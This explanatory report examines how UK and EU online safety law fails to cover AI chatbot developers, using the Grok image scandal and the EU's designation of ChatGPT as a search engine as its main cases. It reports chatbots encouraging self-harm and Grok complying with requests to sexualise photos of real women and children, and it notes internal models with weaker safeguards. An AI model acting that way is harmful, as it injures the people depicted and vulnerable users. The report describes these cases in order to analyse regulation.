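# Regulatory Perimeter Gaps for AI Developers Outside Online Safety Law

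## What a regulatory perimeter is and why chatbots strain platform law

Online safety laws require internet companies to reduce the harm that people encounter on their services. Legislators wrote most of these laws with social networks and search engines in mind, which carry material that other people made or help users find it. Generative AI fits that description poorly. A chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its own answers, usually for one person at a time, and the company that trained the underlying model may never deal with that person. Such a company can contribute to harms much like those on social media and still fall outside these laws.

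OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that its models had reached more than one billion active users, as CTV News reported. In the United Kingdom, children are more likely than adults to use chatbots. Research published by the communications regulator Ofcom in November 2026 found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, against 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily, and about 9% of users aged 8 to 17 have turned to one for company or someone to talk to. The risks can be grave. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) refers to reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or take their own lives.

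### The regulatory perimeter

A regulatory perimeter is the legal line between the firms or activities that a regulator may supervise and those it may not. The term is most common in finance. The UK finance ministry, HM Treasury (2026), describes the perimeter as the activities for which a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Government and Parliament decide where the line runs, as the FCA explains in its perimeter report, and the regulator can only recommend that they move it.

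A perimeter gap exists when an activity or firm that causes harm lies outside the regulatory perimeter although similar ones lie inside it. Buy now, pay later lending was an example. A shopper buys a coat online, a company such as Klarna or Clearpay advances the money, and the shopper repays it in a few interest-free instalments. Until 15 July 2026 the lender needed no authorisation and did not have to follow the FCA's rules, and its customers lacked protections that credit card customers had. According to the consumer organisation Which?, about 10.9 million UK adults, one in five, used such a product in the year to May 2024.

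The gap is now smaller. The FCA's *Buy Now Pay Later* (2026), a page of guidance for consumers, explains that lenders must check whether a customer can afford to repay, and that a customer with a complaint can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. But the new rules apply only where the lender and the shop are different businesses. If the shop itself offers the same instalments on the same coat, the credit is still unregulated, and the shopper may well not notice the difference.

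### Terms for drawing and moving the line

Activity-based scoping applies a rule to anyone who does a certain thing. Entity-based scoping applies a rule to a firm because of what it is (its size, spending or mix of business), and the rule covers everything the firm does. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, give examples from finance. A technical standard for payments that ignores the provider's other business is activity-based, whereas a bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it depends on the bank's lending and funding taken together. For AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on the most advanced systems should cover large developers as companies. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power, regardless of the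 properties of any one model.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging business to fall under lighter rules while the risk stays much the same. For example, limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value concern an activity, but in practice they may bind only banks. Borio and colleagues note that this leaves room for arbitrage, since another kind of lender can make the same loan.

Legislators can also provide for cases they did not foresee. A residual category is a legal class that covers whatever the more specific classes leave out, such as a customs tariff heading for goods "not elsewhere specified". A designation power lets an authority bring a named firm or service under supervision without a new statute. *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes one that the US Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial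 Stability Oversight Council may designate an individual financial firm that is not a bank as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve then supervises it more strictly. A backstop supervisor has authority over firms or risks that no other regulator covers.

### How platform law works

Platform law treats an online service as an intermediary. One person writes a post or uploads a video, the service stores it or helps others find it, and another person sees it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes three kinds of intermediary under EU law: "mere conduits", which pass material along; caching services, which keep temporary copies; and hosting services, such as social networks, which store material at a user's request.

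A safe harbour protects an intermediary from liability for content its users supplied. In the US, Section 230, a 1996 provision, says that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) gives the example that a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for the defamation, while Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. In Europe the protection has conditions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes liability under the EU and UK regimes as depending largely on whether the service knew that material was illegal and what it did after receiving notice.

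The service also has duties regarding the content it carries. Depending on the country, it may have to remove illegal material when someone reports it, assess how its own design could spread harm, or search for harmful material on its own initiative. The largest services generally have the most duties. Both the safe harbour and the duties are based on the premise that the content comes from someone other than the company.

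### Where a generative model departs from the premise

A chatbot user supplies the question and the company's system supplies the answer, but lawyers disagree about whose speech that answer is. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies this as the key question for Section 230, which protects a service only for other people's information. On one reading, set out in Reason, the chatbot itself is the speaker, so the company behind it would have no protection.

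EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, sees a spectrum in which a company keeps its safe harbour for harmful content that the user created, but has none for content to which the company materially contributed in a harmful way. In between, EFF would protect a tool that merely gathers existing material from the web, because a search engine does the same. The courts have not settled the matter. An article on defamation by chatbot in the legal newspaper Daily Journal found no court that had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative output. By August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) saw a distinction emerging in the case law: a platform that uses generative AI to moderate posts may keep its protection, while one that uses it to revise or enhance them may not.

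Europe has a version of the same problem. Some social platforms now have a built-in model whose output users post. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who regard such a post as the joint work of the user and the platform's AI, and therefore as outside the EU's platform rules. AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, complicate things further. Reed and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to promote its business, and the agent then chooses what to write and where to post it. That content is hard to call user-generated in the sense that legislators had in mind.

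A chatbot company can lose the safe harbour in platform law without coming under that law's supervision. If a court holds that a chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, the company must defend lawsuits over those answers, brought by injured people one at a time, after the harm has occurred. The ruling does not give the company a platform's duty to assess risks in advance, because that duty applies to services that carry users' content.

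Even if legislators extended the existing duties to chatbots word for word, the duties would not work well. When a harmful post appears on a social network, other users can report it, journalists and researchers can find it, and the service can take it down. A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person in a private conversation, and that person may be unlikely to complain. Deleting the answer does little good, since the system will compose a new one for the next person who asks. Reed and colleagues describe the precise response of a generative model as unpredictable and irreproducible. Preventing a kind of answer requires changing the model, or the filters and instructions around it, and several companies may control those parts.

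### From developer to user

The developer trains a model, and the deployer offers a product built on it, often after adapting the model to a particular use. Some of the product's output is then shared on a platform, such as a social network. Users may see the output in the deployer's product or on the platform. Reed and colleagues add the "recipient", a person affected by an AI system without having had any part in using it, such as someone whose face appears in a fabricated image.

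One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains its models and also offers ChatGPT, so it is both developer and deployer. In other cases, different parties fill the roles. A small firm might build a companion app on a model it rents from a large developer, and a user of the app might copy a conversation to a social network. These terms can confuse readers of EU law, because the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the business that puts the system to use a "deployer".

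Knowledge about an AI system is scattered along its supply chain. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the limitations of their models but not how people will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. A business that uses the finished product understands its own purposes best but may not know about faults the developer has already found. Confidentiality limits what the companies tell each other. Platform law applies at the point of publication, near the end of the chain, where a company may be able to remove an image but not stop the model from producing another.

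### Four ways of falling out of scope

A company's place in the chain can put it outside rules written for platforms. The first case is a company that only trains or releases a model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. Such a developer hosts no conversations and has no users as platform law defines them. Any precautions it takes must come mostly before release, because afterwards it can't see what people do with their copies or recall them. An entity-based rule of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could still reach this developer, because research spending would trigger it whether or not the company ran a service.

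Other developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to other businesses. OpenAI has more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. Such a developer does operate a service, but the public uses the model through another firm's product. If a regulator has any power in this arrangement, it is usually over the firm that deals with the public. Reed and colleagues object that this firm is then liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They do not think the answer is simply to regulate everyone upstream, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use either. They mention a milder option, in which regulators issue guidance on the information that businesses should demand from their suppliers.

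A company may also offer a chatbot directly to the public and remain out of scope because the chatbot is standalone, meaning it is its own service and not a feature of a social network or search engine. In the United Kingdom, for example, Ofcom places a chatbot outside the online safety regime if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Two chatbots could therefore give a distressed teenager the same dangerous advice, and the law might cover only the one that also searches the web. Many chatbots now do search, and some let users share chatbots they have customised, which is why Lorente and Gardhouse regard ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform. The share of the market that this exclusion covers therefore changes as chatbots' features change.

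Finally, a company may use a model only within the company, which is known as internal deployment. This is furthest from online safety law because no member of the public converses with the model, but it can still affect the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, mention that companies could use advanced models to moderate content, analyse private user data or tune the algorithms that hold people's attention. They are mainly concerned with models that write a company's code and help design its next models. Internal versions, which include "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, often have fewer safeguards than public ones and may have permission to change software or start training runs.

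Even laws written specifically for AI can miss models used only inside a company, because many of their obligations begin when a company places a product on the market. One US federal bill of 2025, by Kwon and Casper's reading, provided for enforcement only once a company released a system externally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the EU AI Act's application to internal use as an open question, while Kwon and Casper think that the Act's wording on systems put into service for a company's "own use" points towards coverage, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research. Even where a law covers internal use, a regulator may not know that there is anything to ask about, because internal products don't produce the complaints and press reports that can draw attention to public ones. Drug companies, by contrast, must give the US Food and Drug Administration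 their trial protocols before testing begins.

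## United Kingdom: the standalone Grok app and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, is the United Kingdom's main law on harm from internet services. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, explains that services within the Act's scope must run systems to protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful and age-inappropriate material. The government has estimated that the Act covers at least 100,000 services in Britain and overseas, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In January 2026, however, a scandal over an AI chatbot exposed a gap in the Act's perimeter. Ofcom could investigate the spread of the chatbot's images on a social network, but not the creation of illegal images in the chatbot's own app.

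### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in 2025. On X, anyone can ask Grok for something in a public post, and Grok's account replies publicly. Grok also has a standalone app and website, where users talk to it one-on-one. Around the turn of the year, X users began replying to photographs of real people, many of them women, asking Grok to undress them or change their clothes. Grok complied and posted the results. Ziady reported for CNN that the chatbot generated sexualised images of women and children on X for weeks and that a global backlash followed.

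Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In a 3 February update, Ofcom (2026) said it was investigating whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of the images spreading on its platform, and to take them down quickly. X has since said publicly that it introduced measures to deal with the problem. Other authorities also acted, including the European Commission, which opened its own case on 26 January.

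Some of the images may have been criminal. British law forbids possessing sexual images of children, including artificial ones, and sharing an intimate image of a person of any age without consent. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting an intimate image without consent has also been an offence. These offences mostly concern the person who requests, keeps or shares an image. The Online Safety Act is meant to make companies look for risks in their products and reduce them before anyone gets hurt.

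### The three tests

The Act covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls under the Act if it meets any one of these definitions and is otherwise outside it.

A user-to-user service lets people share images, messages, comments or other material with other people. A service can meet this definition even if sharing is a minor feature or nobody has used it yet, so a chatbot with a button for showing a conversation to other users may qualify. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The pornography rules apply to companies that themselves publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot, and require them to keep children out with highly effective age checks. Text-only pornography does not count.

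Even if a chatbot meets one of the Act's definitions, the Act does not cover everything it produces. The main duties, on illegal content and children's safety, apply to material that users share with each other and material that people encounter in or through search results. The Act could therefore cover a chatbot's web searches but not the images it generates.

Grok's presence on X raises the fewest difficulties, because X is plainly a user-to-user service. However, Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a law firm's commentary, questions whether the output of a chatbot that the platform controls is regulated content. The Act counts a bot as a user only if the service provider does not control it, and Grok's account belongs to the same corporate group as X. X could therefore argue that a picture in one of Grok's replies is the company's own content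 and not a user's. There are two good answers to this argument. The Act also treats material as a user's own if the user generated it with an automated tool, which fairly describes asking Grok to alter a photograph. And once people repost the picture, Ofcom regards it as user-generated, just as if a person had made it.

The standalone Grok service is harder to classify. It resembles a search service to the extent that it can search the web, but Ofcom's position is that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to the app and receives an altered version. He has not searched the web, and no other user has seen the result. If he then posts it on X, the Act's duties fall on X.

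Replika is a companion app, in which the user talks to an artificial friend or partner. The law firm CMS said in December 2025 that such an app may fall outside the Act because its users engage with the companion and not with each other. It is also not a search service unless it draws on several websites or databases for its answers. Under the Act's pornography rules, the company must check its users' ages if the companion can send sexual pictures. If the companion only writes explicit messages, the company does not have to check ages, and a message encouraging a user to self-harm is also outside the Act. The Act does cover apps on which users publish characters for other people to talk to, because those characters are material that one user shares with another. Companion apps are now common enough that Ofcom has issued a discussion paper on them, which is part of the research collected in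 its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

### Why Ofcom investigated X but not xAI

When Ofcom opened its investigation into X, it was also considering whether to investigate xAI as the provider of the standalone Grok app. On 3 February it announced that it was not doing so for the time being. The reason is that the Act's main duties do not cover the making of images, which would be the wrong in the standalone app. The case against X concerns the spread of images among users, which a social network's duties do cover, largely regardless of who or what made them.

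Ofcom was still examining whether to investigate xAI under the pornography rules for failing to use highly effective age checks, and it continued to demand answers from the company about the risks that Grok posed. Those rules protect children from seeing pornography but do not protect the people depicted in it. xAI could comply by checking that every user was an adult, but an adult could still ask for a sexual image of a neighbour. Some of the pictures, such as one of a woman whose clothes Grok had replaced with a bikini, might not have been pornographic.

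Whether data protection law applies depends largely on whether an organisation handles personal data, so xAI could come under it without having any users who post to each other. But the law helps only where a real person's data is involved, which excludes wholly invented figures. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, began an investigation into X and xAI that covers the development and deployment of Grok. It is looking at whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

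The X case has moved slowly. By 3 February Ofcom had sent X legally binding requests for information and was analysing evidence. If it concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond in full before making a final one. Ofcom said this typically takes months. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance it can ask a court to make broadband providers block a site, but it described the legal bar as high and did not expect to use the power routinely. Eleven months after the investigation opened, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport recounted the case in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) without reporting any outcome.

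### From announcement to power

Ministers knew about the gap before the Grok images appeared. In November 2025, an MP warned Parliament that chatbots were prompting young people to harm and kill themselves, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. The minister replied that the Act covered chatbots with live search or user-to-user features, and that the Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, had commissioned work on any gaps. According to CMS, Kendall planned to ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of the chatbots already covered, and she raised the possibility of new legislation.

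After the scandal, the government moved faster. *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, attributes this to growing pressure over online safety and the misuse of AI tools. On 15 February the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, spoke the next day of "closing loopholes that put children at risk", as Ziady reported. The amendment only allowed the government to require chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content, so no company had to do anything new until ministers used that power.

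The law firm CMS describes the change, amendment 429A, as giving the Secretary of State broad powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation to address harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an existing Act, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not alter it. The Treasury changes the perimeter of financial regulation by order in much the same way.

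The power is now part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It extends to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Ministers may use it against illegal AI-generated content, such as a sexual image of a child, and against the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. The second use can apply even when the content itself is legal. An email asking a pensioner to confirm her bank details might contain nothing illegal, but a chatbot that writes a thousand such emails for a fraudster is facilitating fraud.

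The same Act uses criminal law instead for "nudification" tools, meaning software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Stephenson Harwood notes that it is now an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply one. Because the offence is defined by activity, it applies to the tool's maker whether or not they run a service or have any users. A general-purpose model is a less obvious target for the offence than an app built only to create such images.

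### The December 2026 consultation

The government's consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers want views on how to close the gaps, not whether to close them. It also reports that they propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, said the rules had to be "effective, proportionate, and future proof".

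DCMS gives the standalone chatbot as its main example, and it wants people to have the same protection from illegal content whichever kind of chatbot they use. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Such a scheme would bring both the standalone Grok service and Replika within Ofcom's remit. The list isn't final, since DCMS asks respondents which services the regulations should cover.

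AI agents, which act for a user, are the hardest tools to fit within the power. A chatbot usually causes harm through the content it generates, and a regulator can assess whether that content is illegal. An agent might instead open accounts, send invoices or contact strangers, and each message could be harmless when read alone. The part of the power that covers facilitating offences suits agents better than the part that covers illegal content.

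The proposals probably do not reach a company that only trains models. DCMS describes the duties as falling on service providers, and Stephenson Harwood says the underlying power concerns internet services. A developer that only publishes a model's weights does not run an internet service, so it would seem to fall outside the proposals. It is less clear whether they reach a developer that sells other businesses access to its model over the internet. That developer runs a service that can produce illegal content, but the regulations could place the duties on the firm that deals with the public.

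Under the proposals, a provider in the new category would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal material and lower that risk. Ofcom could investigate a provider that failed to do so and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Chatbot companies would mostly have to prevent illegal material from being generated, since they would have little content to take down.

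Some existing duties would carry over fairly easily to chatbot companies. In an open letter about generative AI on services already within the Act, Ofcom listed risk assessments, a named person accountable for compliance and an easy way for users to report illegal material. A chatbot company could do the first two much as a social network does. User reports would help less because, as DCMS acknowledges, the conversations are private. Ofcom learned of the Grok images because they were on a public network. If users had made them only in the app, Ofcom might have learned of them much later.

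### Objections to the repair

Ministers will write the new rules under a power that Parliament granted in a hurry. According to Pinsent Masons, the Crime and Policing Bill had passed the Commons in the summer of 2025 and was at a late stage in the Lords when the government announced its amendment. MPs had therefore finished their detailed work on the bill before the power was added. Later ministers with other priorities could also use the power, though few people would object to its first use, against child abuse images and encouragement to suicide. This concern is partly addressed by the limits on the power, the consultation and the need to put the regulations before Parliament, which DCMS expects to do in 2027.

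The government defends the new power mainly on grounds of speed. Pinsent Masons reports that the government wanted powers to "act fast … within months" where the evidence called for action, and the history of the Online Safety Act is a fair argument against waiting for another statute. The white paper behind the Act came out in 2019, and Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. Most of it was enforceable by July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, and Woodhouse gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation. But using the new power has not been especially quick either. The consultation will close more than a year after Ofcom opened its investigation into X, and the regulations will come later still.

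Graham Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet law, doubts that amendments can do much to speed up the Online Safety Act regime. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), he observes that three years after the Act became law, its supporters think Ofcom too cautious, while its critics complain of unclear scope, excessive removal of users' posts and a chilling effect on small forums. He attributes the delay to the Act's design, which leaves most of the detail to a regulator. Any defensible scheme of that kind, he argues, needs safeguards and procedures around the regulator, and Ofcom was always likely to take years to write and consult on dozens of documents. Ofcom similarly told the House of Lords that it must consult, gather evidence, respect human rights law and hear from the firms it regulates, although it is looking for ways to work faster.

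If Smith is right about the cause, a new category of AI services will have the same problem, since Ofcom will presumably need to write new guidance for it and consult on that too. The new category will also make the Act harder to read. A company that offers a chatbot with search, sharing and image generation might have to work out which functions count as user-to-user, which as search and which fall in the new category, and then apply different duties to each. A single set of duties for all chatbots would be simpler, but it would mean amending the parts of the Act that already cover some of them.

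Another objection is that the fix covers only illegal content, a point Stephenson Harwood makes about the new Act as a whole. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that a chatbot that searches the web must already protect children from harmful or age-inappropriate material as well as illegal material. If the regulations go no further than the power, a standalone chatbot will have only the duties on illegal content. Advice on extreme dieting given to a thirteen-year-old is usually legal, so a standalone chatbot would not have to protect her from it, although one that searches the web would. DCMS set out to remove this kind of difference.

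Illegality is also a difficult test to apply to chatbot output, because whether content is illegal often depends on the intention behind it. The offence of encouraging suicide, for example, requires that the person meant to encourage it, and a chatbot has no intentions that a court would recognise. For bots, the test under the Online Safety Act is instead the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control them. This works for a fraudster running fake accounts, but works badly for a company that never wanted its chatbot to discuss suicide and has filters meant to prevent it. Taylor Wessing points out that a service is not required to act on something that does not meet the Act's definition of illegal content. A duty to reduce the risk of illegal output could therefore be weak for some of the worst conversations unless the regulations address this problem.

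Other harms are further still from the criminal law, because a chatbot can cause them without producing anything illegal. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* tests British law against four imagined AI assistants and finds significant gaps in every case. One gives people on legal aid wrong advice about housing or benefits, and they lose money they were entitled to. Another is a companion that slowly reinforces a user's political views until they become more intolerant.

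The government says it is dealing with children separately. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* reports that the government plans to require AI chatbots to introduce breaks for users under 18. That measure concerns product design and would apply even when the conversation is harmless. The government is also preparing to ban under-16s from social media, but Smith quotes a minister describing the ban as covering "user-to-user platforms whose purpose is to enable online interaction". On that wording, the ban would not stop a fourteen-year-old from using a companion app.

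Some in the House of Lords also doubt how well the Act works where it does apply. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, chair of the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry, noted a recent Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child safety duties took effect. Nine months is a short time, and the finding provides little evidence about chatbots, but it counts against assuming that children will be safer as soon as Ofcom regulates a service. It also lends some support to a wider duty on companies to make their products safe by design, regardless of which legal category a harmful answer belongs to.

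Product safety law requires manufacturers to sell safe goods, but in the United Kingdom it covers only tangible items. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, under which ministers make product safety rules, defines a product that way. The maker of a talking teddy bear with a chatbot inside must therefore ensure that the toy is safe, but product safety law doesn't impose that duty on the developer of the same chatbot when a child downloads it to a phone.

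## European Union: ChatGPT regulated as a search engine

The European Union regulates ChatGPT under an existing legal category, while the United Kingdom plans a new one for AI services. The EU adopted its main platform law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which supervises the largest services under the DSA, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission also enforces the part of the AI Act that covers companies training general-purpose models, whether or not they run a service for the public.

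### Service types and the 45 million threshold

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) applies to intermediary services. The type that matters most for chatbots is hosting, which means storing material at a user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public at their request. The law's recitals, its explanatory opening paragraphs, treat information as public if a potentially unlimited number of people can reach it without anyone deciding whom to admit. A social network is therefore a platform, but a private email service is not. A minor feature that cannot work without the main service, such as an online newspaper's comments section, does not make the service a platform.

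The law defines search engines but does not make clear whether they are conduits, caches or hosts. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, member states' governments wanted to list search engines as a separate type, with the same protection from liability as caching services, but the final text left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that a search engine must be a kind of hosting service, since it stores people's queries to improve and personalise the results.

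The heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission can designate one that reaches the threshold as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The Commission cannot designate a chatbot that is neither a platform nor a search engine, however many people use it.

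### The decision on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six-month reporting period, nearly three times the threshold. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its next figure in late April 2026, while the Commission was still assessing the service. That figure was 159.1 million for the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. The count on OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, has since risen to about 185.6 million.

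The threshold was never in doubt, but the Commission took ten months to decide how to classify ChatGPT. Its published reasoning is brief. The press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. Google Search and Microsoft Bing were already in this category. The Commission designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as platforms on the same day.

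OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, four months after the Commission notified it. It must assess and act on the systemic risks of its service, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' physical and mental well-being. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI needs a yearly independent audit and a compliance function separate from the rest of its business. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

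These duties go beyond illegal content. OpenAI must also consider risks to minors, such as ChatGPT giving a thirteen-year-old advice on extreme dieting, at least when the advice comes from a web search. The United Kingdom's new power over standalone chatbots would probably not cover such advice.

OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before it releases any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects this to be more demanding for AI companies than for older services, because AI companies' models and features change quickly and there is little guidance. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which supports designation, gives estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for one large platform's compliance costs. The lower figure comes from the research arm of a technology industry association, and neither estimate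 was made with chatbots in mind.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers vetted by regulators can request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, while other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Public access is less useful here than on a social network because most conversations are private. Vetted access may be the only way for outsiders to learn how often ChatGPT gives a particular kind of harmful answer. OpenAI must also publish an archive of the advertisements it has begun showing in ChatGPT.

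### Whether a chatbot searches "all websites"

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all those in a particular language. The results can be "in any format" but must contain information related to the query.

ChatGPT does not search every website. It relies on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, and website owners can opt out of its results. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" in the definition allow for such gaps. Google also lets website owners opt out and indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, yet nobody doubts that it is a search engine. The format of ChatGPT's answers is even less of an obstacle, because the definition covers results in any format. ChatGPT writes a paragraph where an older search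 engine would list links, but Google and Bing now show AI-written summaries too.

The AI Act supports this reading. Under its recital 119, the DSA's rules on search engines should be read in a technology-neutral way, and the recital gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and works the results into its answer. The Commission also favoured substance over form when it fined X €120 million in December 2025, taking what Verfassungsblog quotes as a "functional approach" to deciding who provided the service. But Verfassungsblog found in February 2026 that no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, and OpenAI could still test the question in court. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both challenged their designations, though the EU's General Court dismissed both cases in 2025.

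The legal argument for treating ChatGPT as a search engine is much weaker when it answers from its training, without searching the web. Lorente and Gardhouse would still call it a search engine, because the model has absorbed much of the internet and retrieves that knowledge on request, much as a search engine consults its index. This strains the definition, which requires a search of websites. A model answering from its training searches no websites and usually cannot trace an answer to its source. Read that loosely, the definition would nearly cover a digital encyclopaedia too. The Commission did not need Lorente and Gardhouse's argument, because it relied on ChatGPT's ability to search the web.

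The difference also affects who counts as a user. OpenAI counts only people who use the search feature. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone, because the system decides when to search and, by a figure they cite, does so for about 46% of queries. The choice of method made no difference for ChatGPT, but it could for a rival. If a chatbot had 60 million monthly users in the EU and only half of them received an answer based on a web search, the Commission could designate it under the broader count but not under OpenAI's.

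### The platform label and the safe harbour

Lorente and Gardhouse would have gone further than the Commission and treated ChatGPT as a platform too. Their main evidence is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users create by adding their own instructions and documents. They can publish these in a searchable directory open to any registered user, much as people publish videos on a video site. Ordinary conversations do not meet the definition of a platform, because even those that users share by link do not appear in a public directory. Lorente and Gardhouse want OpenAI's risk assessment to include the platform-like features. OpenAI might reply that custom GPTs are a minor feature that cannot work without ChatGPT. No public figures show how many Europeans use them.

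Others are glad that the Commission did not label ChatGPT a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label could imply that the model's output is third-party material. OpenAI might then use the safe harbour to avoid liability for answers its own system wrote.

The text of the DSA largely addresses this worry. Under Recital 18, the safe harbour does not cover information that the provider itself supplies, or cases where the provider's active role gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information. Protection therefore depends on who supplied each piece of information, whatever the service is called. If a user published a custom GPT whose instructions contained illegal material, OpenAI might be protected until it learned of the material and failed to act. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine would not extend that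 protection to answers ChatGPT composes.

Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's output falls outside the definition of hosting, and they rest their case on users' prompts and custom GPTs. They leave open whether a safe harbour designed for other people's content still makes sense for systems that produce their own. The difficult cases are those where a user and the model both contribute to the content. For example, a custom GPT might give a stranger dangerous medical advice because its creator told it to recommend a certain remedy. The recital offers little help in dividing responsibility between the creator, who supplied the idea, and OpenAI, whose model supplied the words.

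### What the designation covers

Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, uses a local election to show the limits of the designation. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the DSA should apply because the user is searching for information. If the user then discusses whom to vote for in the same session, the DSA may not apply, even if the conversation contains misinformation. The second exchange may be riskier because its answers are tailored to one voter and may not include links to check.

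Recital 15 supports this narrow reading. It provides that where the law covers only some of a company's services, the law's rules apply only to those services. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service. But they observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Separating them would be hard because search and chat share a text box and ChatGPT can switch between them without being asked.

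Article 34 may cover the chat function. It requires a designated company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic ones. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. It determines whether to search, what to look for and how to word the result, so its connection to search is much like that of a recommendation algorithm to a social network. If it is a related system, OpenAI must assess the risks that stem from it, which could include risks from conversations in which no search took place. According to the Commission's press release, designation also lets it investigate "any related system".

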